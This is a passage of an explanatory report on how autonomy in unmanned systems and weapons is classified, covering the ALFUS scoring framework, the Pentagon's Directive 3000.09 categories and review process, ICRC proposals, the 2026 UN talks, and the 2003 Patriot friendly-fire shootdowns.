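| Kind of orders it can accept | 9 | 4 |
| **Human independence (average)** | **8** | **3** |
| **Mission complexity** | **5** | **5** |

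Mission complexity stays at 5 because the robot must deliver the same supplies to the same people by the same deadline. This choice is debatable, since some members of the ALFUS group thought a person and a machine might break the same mission into different tasks, which would change its complexity. Others thought a mission's requirements should be the same whether a person or a machine performs it.

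The mission score stays at 5, but the environment score rises from 2 to 7 because the environment is much harder, and the independence score falls from 8 to 3 because the robot needs far more help. A commander could decide from these scores that one person at a base might look after several robots on the road, but that each robot in the rubble needs its own operator and perhaps soldiers to protect that operator.

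If the commander combines the three scores into one number, most of this disappears:

| Weights | Cleared road | Rubble and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Environment counts double | 4.25 | 5.50 |
| Independence counts double | 5.75 | 4.50 |

With equal weights, both trips score exactly 5. From the road to the rubble, the environment score rises by 5 and the independence score falls by 5, so the changes cancel out whenever those two axes have the same weight. The robot seems more capable in the rubble if whoever chooses the weights gives more to the environment, and more capable on the road if they give more to independence.

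The scores were chosen to cancel exactly, which most real scores wouldn't do. But the problem is common, because a hard environment tends to raise one score while making a robot need more help, which lowers another.

Huang and colleagues generally agreed that a single index would be too simple, and greyed it out in a diagram of the framework. But they wondered whether profiles of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) might represent comparable capabilities, since each adds up to 15. An appendix tries a similar idea with scores from 0 to 3 on each axis, so a total of 6 could come from 2 + 2 + 2 or from 3 + 3 + 0. If the zero is for independence, a remotely controlled robot on a difficult mission in a difficult environment gets the same total as a robot with middling scores on all three axes.

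### How far ALFUS answers the critics

ALFUS avoids most of the criticism that levels ignore the environment, as long as people keep its three scores separate. Two vehicles with the same independence score can have very different environment scores, and a reader can see that difference immediately. With the SAE driving levels, the reader would have to look up each vehicle's ODD.

Huang and colleagues also propose that a mission's risk grows with the gap between what it requires and what the system can do on any of the three ALFUS axes. Suppose the rubble-filled street scores 7 and tests have shown that the robot can manage only up to 4 unaided. The gap of 3 is a reason to send an operator with the robot, which its level of autonomy alone wouldn't provide. They present this link between gap and risk only as a hypothesis, without data on whether larger gaps lead to more failures, and warn that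 some risk can remain even when there is no gap.

The framework handles the use case less well. Mission complexity mainly measures how difficult a job is, but an easy job can be very important. Taking blood to a field hospital and taking batteries to a store may involve the same route, deadline and subtasks, but a failed blood delivery could kill someone. The group listed risk and safety among its measures of a task, but they may hardly affect the score once an evaluator averages them with the number of subtasks and vehicles.

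Intervention time can also mislead. If jamming cuts off an operator who has no cable, the time spent intervening falls to zero, and that measure alone would make the robot seem more independent. ALFUS bases its performance standards on the mission's goals, so an evaluator would have to check that the robot had delivered the supplies before giving it any credit for independence.

### Why it was hard to use

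The group had other problems besides choosing the weights. Many of the scales for the environment were still "to be defined" in 2007, and the group hadn't settled how to measure workload. It considered counting mouse clicks or screens, and timing how long an operator could look away. The axes also partly overlapped. An ambush makes both the environment and the mission more complex, so an evaluator who scores it on both axes may count it twice.

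Scores from different programmes might not be comparable. Huang and colleagues ask whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot, since neither needs a person. They conclude that totally different contexts might produce the same score. They also ask whether a large ground vehicle should score higher than a small one because it can cross wide ditches, or lower because it can't use narrow bridges.

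Scoring a robot also takes a lot of work. If its missions consist of 40 basic tasks, with 15 measures for each task and 10 environments, an evaluator has to assign 6,000 scores. These figures are invented and probably low for a vehicle with several missions. Huang and colleagues admit that analysing every mission in every required environment would take "an enormous amount of effort". The software tool was supposed to reduce the work, but the group stopped focusing on it until people could agree on the measures.

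Users also wanted something simple to show decision-makers. Future Combat Systems, a large US Army programme that joined the workshops in 2004, defined five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human-directed operation, human-aided operation and autonomous operation. The list covers only the division of work between people and machines, which is also all that ALFUS means by "level of autonomy". Without the other two ALFUS scores, the list is open to the criticism that it ignores use and environment.

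### What became of ALFUS

The working group later became a performance-measures subcommittee at SAE, according to Huang in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*. By 2007, other organisations were using or citing the ALFUS vocabulary in standards for unmanned systems, a Pentagon safety guide and performance measures for rescue robots. NIST was also building test arenas for rescue robots with adjustable levels of difficulty. An arena covers far fewer conditions than ALFUS tried to describe, but it lets engineers watch a robot fail without first agreeing on a formula for scoring the difficulty of rubble.

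The full scoring method was less successful. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining tests rather than a test that can be run, and reports that its drawbacks prevent direct implementation. It also discusses a later measure, Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential, which leaves out the context that ALFUS includes.

*Beyond Pixie Dust*, a February 2022 briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, objects that ALFUS doesn't specifically address unmanned aircraft. Aircraft are within its scope, but the objection is partly fair because many of ALFUS's detailed examples concern soil, ditches and bridges. The institute wanted an aircraft-specific framework that would distinguish the core functions needed to fly without direct human control from those needed for the mission.

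According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the institute's Heather Penney complained that the Pentagon's existing categories sort drones by size, weight and altitude. They therefore don't separate drones by autonomy, and a small drone that a soldier steers by hand could share a category with one that explores a building by itself.

Other writers doubted that another scale would help. CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, found even the word "autonomy" difficult to define. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, counted ALFUS among several competing aviation scales and called the idea of levels unsound. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed new levels while acknowledging that many already existed. They identify defining the environment as one of the biggest challenges in classifying a flying robot. They have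 a commercial interest in how customers grade drones, but on this point they agree with the NIST group, which was struggling with the same question 17 years earlier.

Some military descriptions use much broader categories than any of these scales. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) distinguishes remotely controlled drones from "semi-autonomous" ones, which carry out commands such as a change of course while a human operator makes the decisions. It classes many large drones that can take off and land automatically as semi-autonomous, and adds that an operator on site typically monitors them. Knowing that an operator is monitoring the drone is more useful for judging oversight than knowing its category.

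The vocabulary was still causing confusion in December 2025, when Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, urged the Royal Australian Air Force to stop treating "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms. The air force is moving from remotely piloted aircraft to autonomous ones that work alongside crewed aircraft. A buyer who confuses the two terms could pay for an aircraft that adapts when its radio is jammed and get one that only follows its programmed route.

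## How weapons are classed by human control

The military scales for unmanned vehicles rate the whole machine, including how it moves and navigates. Weapons policy mostly concerns whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. In this sense, a gun fixed to a ship's deck that picks its own targets is more autonomous than a drone that crosses a desert unaided but fires only at a tank its operator has picked. The Pentagon sorts weapons into a few categories on this basis, then considers how it plans to use them before deciding how much scrutiny they need.

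### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and carrying out the attack. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, and on the loop if the weapon can attack without approval but they can supervise and stop it. Humans are out of the loop if nobody can supervise or stop the weapon after starting it. Being in the loop resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, and being on the loop is closer to level 6.

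The same weapon can fit more than one of these descriptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The classification depends partly on the procedure the armed forces choose, which they could change without building a new drone.

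The terms also leave out how well the human can judge a target. An operator who has to approve 40 targets in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each. That operator is in the loop, but may know less about each target than a supervisor on the loop knows about a building they have watched for an hour.

Officials still use the phrase "in the loop" to reassure the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same story describes targeting doctrine, approved that April, that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor it, and suggests that US forces may one day need completely autonomous systems. Both can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. But the Pentagon's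 main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase didn't appear in the original policy, and it isn't in the 2023 version either.

### The Pentagon's categories

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and changed slightly in May 2017. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) includes that change. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. The table paraphrases the current definitions.

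| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; the weapon may track the target, time the shot and home in |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Doesn't need to do anything |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |

The directive classes a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets even if the operator does nothing. People often treat supervised weapons instead as a middle step between semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop.

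An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. The group can't be every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the definition doesn't settle whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or choosing their own targets.

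A weapon's surroundings can also affect its category. The Pentagon counts "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that make it likely that only targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view. This is fairly easy to achieve against a lone warship in the open ocean. In a busy strait, a ferry might be in view when the seeker switches on, which would make the same missile harder to class as semi-autonomous.

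As with the SAE driving levels, a weapon's category also depends on what its designers intended, so outsiders may be unable to determine it by observing an attack. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which its maker disputes. The lack of a link doesn't prove full autonomy, because an operator might have selected the target beforehand.

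The directive may soon change. In a mid-2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. As of late November 2026, that deadline has passed but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The 2023 revision added a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs a special review by senior officials. A programme office works through these questions and stops at the first "yes":

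1. Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or does an earlier senior approval still cover it? If so, it needs no new senior review.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment, and does it defend a base or vehicle with people aboard against time-critical or saturation attacks? If so, it is exempt.
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? If so, it is exempt.
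4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some kinds of jamming do? If so, it is exempt.

If every answer is "no", three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

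A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. If four arrive together, an operator who had to approve each shot would have about 12 seconds per missile, including the time the ship's gun needs to hit it.

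The rows below show how much the use matters. Each has the same hardware, a hypothetical radar-guided gun that can choose its own targets.

| Use of the gun | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defends a crewed frigate from a missile salvo, with an operator supervising | No | Supervised defence of people against a sudden attack |
| Defends a staffed airbase from a swarm of drones, with an operator supervising | No | The same exemption covers bases |
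| Defends an uncrewed patrol boat, with an operator supervising from shore | No | A separate exemption covers uncrewed vessels |
| Defends the frigate, but nobody can stop it | Yes | No operator supervises it |
| Defends the frigate by firing at swimmers | Yes | The exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| Goes forward on a vehicle to hunt enemy artillery | Yes | It is attacking, not defending |
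| Fires only at targets the operator selects, with no autonomous mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |

Under the policy, whether the gun needs the review therefore depends on both its category and its use. A buyer who knew only that it was "operator-supervised autonomous" couldn't tell, since it might be used to defend the frigate or to hunt artillery. Knowing only the use wouldn't be enough either, because the review also depends on whether someone can stop the gun.

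This addresses part of the critics' complaint about levels, and the rules for modified weapons address more of it. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures mean that the old approval no longer covers it. A weapon approved for open desert might need a new review before the armed forces could use it in a city, even if its code had not changed. By contrast, a driving feature that moved from a quiet suburb to a crowded city centre could keep its level under SAE's rules.

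Reviewers must check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or request more instructions if it can't. They also look at the risk to anyone who isn't a target, plans for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon goes into use, there must be evidence that trained people can operate it properly, and a plan for monitoring changes in how and where they use it.

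Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but they still need ordinary testing and legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for other weapons. The directive does not apply at all to some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases relies on an operator to stop mistakes, but it applies to attacks that may be too fast or too numerous for an operator to assess. The Pentagon has good reasons for accepting this, since the people being defended may die if firing is delayed. But a supervisor with ten seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft isn't a strong safeguard, as the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 showed.

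### How much judgment is appropriate

The directive requires every weapon it covers, exempt or not, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate". Such judgment is broader than control of each shot, because a commander can exercise it before launch by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target.

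According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of human judgment changes with the environment. It also depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. Under a rule that a person must approve every shot, a ship could respond too slowly to a missile attack and be sunk. The same rule might do little good in a city if the operator approves a strike from a blurred picture without knowing that a school bus is about to turn into the street.

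Critics object that the phrase sets no minimum. Reviewers could decide that launching a weapon involves enough human judgment, and so approve one that nobody supervises afterwards. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

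Pentagon officials reply that the directive sets requirements for weapons and was never meant to ban particular ones (Breaking Defense, 2023). The same article quotes Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, as saying in 2022 that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". A later Breaking Defense article (2023) found that advocates and experts mostly saw the new version as a clearer procedure. The directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the review, but it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

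The reply is a sound objection to a single minimum for every weapon, but a weaker one to different minimums for different uses, because the Pentagon already sets some of these. For example, a gun that defends a crewed ship qualifies for the Pentagon's exemption only if an operator can stop it and it attacks only equipment. The Pentagon could set similar conditions for weapons that search for targets in towns, and still let commanders add more.

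According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security knows of no reports to the contrary. But the directive allows such a weapon if the reviewers approve it. Because the reviews aren't public, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the reviewers haven't approved one.

### Three questions about one weapon

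In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz argued that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision being automated. A machine can score high on one and low on another. A land mine and a toaster are both simple and work without a human once set, but they automate very different decisions.

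The three dimensions distinguish between weapons that might fall into the same category. For example, a ship's close-in gun is a last defence against missiles, while a loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator supervises both and can call off an attack, both are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

| Dimension | Ship's close-in gun | Loitering munition over a city |
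|---|---|---|
| Command relationship | Human on the loop, with seconds to intervene | Human on the loop while the radio link works, out of it if the enemy jams the link |
| Complexity of the machine | Fairly simple rules about speed, height and direction | Image recognition that must tell an army lorry from a delivery lorry |
| Decision being automated | Whether to shoot an object flying fast towards the ship | Which of many vehicles to destroy, and whether this is a safe moment |

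The munition makes a much harder decision than the gun, and its mistakes are harder to predict. An enemy can also change the munition's command relationship mid-flight by jamming it. Someone who looked only at the command relationship might find the gun more worrying, because its operator has less time to intervene.

Greater complexity doesn't always make a weapon worse. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, homes in on radar signals. That is a simpler task than recognising vehicles on video, and an engineer can predict fairly well what will set it off. But a simple seeker would attack a radar next to a hospital just as it would attack one on a hilltop, while a more complex seeker might be able to recognise the hospital.

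Scharre and Horowitz's scheme describes a system better than a single level does, but it still has no separate dimension for the operating environment, which comes in only through the decision. This can be a problem because the gun's decision to shoot a fast object flying towards the ship is much riskier near an airport than in mid-ocean, although all three entries in the table would stay almost the same.

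### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts use and environment at the centre. Under the position it published in 2021, governments would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people directly. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons in several ways:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles.
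- **Area and duration:** how far the weapon may search and for how long.
- **Scale:** how much force it may apply, including the number of attacks.
- **Situation of use:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian buildings.

The ICRC also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. It doesn't treat supervision as enough by itself.

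Area and duration matter because a weapon that searches a larger area or for longer can examine more objects, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies one in every 1,000 harmless objects as a target, there is no real target nearby, and its mistakes are independent. If it examines *n* objects, the chance of at least one false target is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Search | Objects examined | Chance of at least one false target |
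|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 5 | 0.5% |
| City, for 4 minutes | 200 | 18% |
| City, for 40 minutes | 2,000 | 86% |

The software and the level of supervision are the same in each row. The number of wrong attacks also depends on how many munitions are used. One munition that searches the city for 40 minutes can make only one wrong attack, because the attack destroys it. Ten munitions that each search a different district for 4 minutes would examine the same 2,000 vehicles but make nearly two wrong attacks on average, unless someone stopped them.

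Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a system that mistakes one ambulance for an army vehicle will probably mistake others like it. The danger may therefore be much lower in one city and much higher in the next, which makes the exact percentages unreliable but the place of use more important.

The Pentagon's directive also limits the time and area in which a weapon can carry out its attacks, but those limits must match the commander's intentions. Subject to the law of war and other rules, a commander could intend a weapon to search a whole city for six hours. The ICRC wants binding international rules to restrict that choice.

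The close-in gun would meet most of the ICRC's conditions in the open ocean, while the loitering munition would fail the condition about civilians. If governments applied that condition literally, it would also rule out a gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base in a city, even though switching the gun off could put both the base and its neighbours in more danger. The ICRC offers the condition as an example of a limit, so negotiators could make an exception for this kind of defence.

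### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair developed the elements in a "rolling text", which delegates revised from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations.

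On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The experts finished that night, and they did adopt a report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and contains restrictions on weapons that can't comply.

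Human Rights Watch complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version covers only the law of armed conflict, not international law as a whole, and omits ethical considerations and all references to design and development. Delegates also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of the references to predictability and reliability is probably the most serious for concerns about the operating environment, because a commander can't exercise much judgment over a weapon without knowing how it will behave in a particular place.

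Two governments can agree that a weapon which selects its own targets is autonomous and still disagree on the harder question of whether a person must supervise it or whether it is enough for a person to choose the time and place of the attack.

The argument moved to the treaty's review conference in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were against. Other reported totals measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the CCW, or 55% of its membership.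 In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for an instrument that need not be binding.

These majorities were not enough because the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on the last night was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

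The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. He may be right, since Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules there, but a treaty made elsewhere might not include the countries that build many of these weapons.

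## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within eleven days, killing all three people aboard. Patriot uses radar and guided missiles to destroy aircraft and incoming missiles. In the same war, its crews fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did damage. The division of work between crews and computers seems to have been much the same in the successes and the failures, so the incidents are a useful test of what a system's level of autonomy can predict.

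### Semi-automatic and automatic

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects, but the system doesn't fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. In the seconds before a launch, the crew can question the computer's classification, ask headquarters what else is in the area, and hold fire or halt the engagement. They can also abort the missile in flight.

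Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist who had studied Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from an engineer at the main contractor. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a very high risk of mistakes, whereas Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

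That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army left the war trusting the automatic mode.

In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

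### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The pilot began his descent, and a Patriot battery's radar picked up the aircraft.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
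3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It got no reply.
4. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, launched a missile in self-defence.
5. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The board wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal described an "autonomous mode" that led the system to misclassify the aircraft. But the board meant that the battery was cut off from its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, not that the computer fired by itself. The British account says the crew decided to fire but doesn't specify the firing mode. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode but doesn't describe this battery's settings that night.

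The accounts also differ on how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds but doesn't explain the figure. He may be measuring a shorter part of the sequence than the British board did.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

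On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account. One battery mistook White's aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other operators more confident that the aircraft was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

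In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile that didn't exist and found White's aircraft.

Both accounts include a non-existent missile and an order from the command centre, but they differ on whether the order was to fire. Hawley's version explains more of the technical sequence, although he published it almost 14 years later. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the operators were fooled.

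### What the inquiries found

The British board found many contributory causes. One was that Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover many types from around the world. A Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A reply on Mode 4, the encrypted channel, would have prevented the engagement. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another cause, but if the power failure had disabled both channels, loading the codes would have made no difference.

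The Defense Science Board (2005) found a much wider identification problem. Its Patriot task force reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it. The full report is secret, but the published summary also describes poor communication between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships, which could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield.

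The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. But communication did not prevent the F/A-18 incident, in which two batteries and a command centre were in contact and reinforced one another's mistake.

Operating practice was the other main problem. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to the British board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Central Command found no negligence. It also concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

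### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said such a design would be needed for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. Even counting those, there were more than 2,700 friendly flights for each missile.

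The table compares Iraq with an invented mass attack, using the same rate of mistakes: two for every 41,000 friendly flights.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 500 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 300 |
| Expected mistaken engagements | 2 | 0.02 |
| Mistakes as a share of all engagements | 18% | Less than 0.01% |

Jamming and confusion would probably cause more mistakes per flight in a real mass attack, but even if mistakes were 100 times as common, they would still make up less than 1% of engagements. So a crew in a mass attack would be right to trust an alarm that a crew in Iraq should have doubted.

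The 18% is only a rough guide to Patriot's reliability, because it comes from 11 engagements. If those were a random sample, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Flights are also an imperfect measure of Patriot's chances to make a mistake, since one aircraft might pass several batteries and another none. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the region had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

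Some false alarms may not have led to a launch. A CBS-11 News reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battery found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles (CBS-11 News, 2004).

### Boredom, drills and trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate.

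They concluded that the problem had begun years before the war. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information didn't reach crew training or operating procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. Crews practised routines such as setting up the equipment much more than they practised judging a doubtful track, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people.

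*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research in which even motivated people had trouble concentrating on a quiet screen for more than about half an hour. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a firing decision that rests on conscious judgement. An operator who approves whatever the computer recommends doesn't meet this definition. Patriot could therefore be classed as level 5, with a person approving every shot, while the computer made the decision in practice.

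The study has some weaknesses. The team knew how the incidents had ended and didn't compare the crews involved with similar crews who had held their fire. Vane had already complained of an "absolute trust in automation" when he asked for help, and Hawley had been warning about the same problem since 1992. But later evidence supports Hawley. In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to correct problems from the war, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still common. The test crews were also poorly trained, so the results can't separate the effects of training and software, but they show that new software wasn't enough.

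After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but it also largely ended Patriot's role in the war, because crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile hits, though fortunately there were no more to shoot down.

### Would a level have warned anyone?

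Changing one thing at a time is a rough way to separate the setting from the automation:

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working IFF reply | Would have prevented the engagement, according to the British board | Uncertain, since the computer may have been tracking interference |
| Criteria based on Iraq's own missiles | Probably no alarm | Uncertain |
| Return routes clear of Patriot batteries | Probably no alarm | Probably no aircraft for the missile to find |
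| Semi-automatic mode | Perhaps no difference, since the crew chose to fire | No launch in Hawley's account; no difference in Central Command's |

The setting and the way the Army used Patriot mostly explain the loss of the Tornado. Requiring human approval wouldn't have saved its crew if the Patriot operators were ready to give it, as the British account suggests. The computer's classification of the aircraft, which both firing modes use, was probably the automation that mattered most. The degree of automation may have been decisive in the loss of the F/A-18, but only if Hawley is right about the order.

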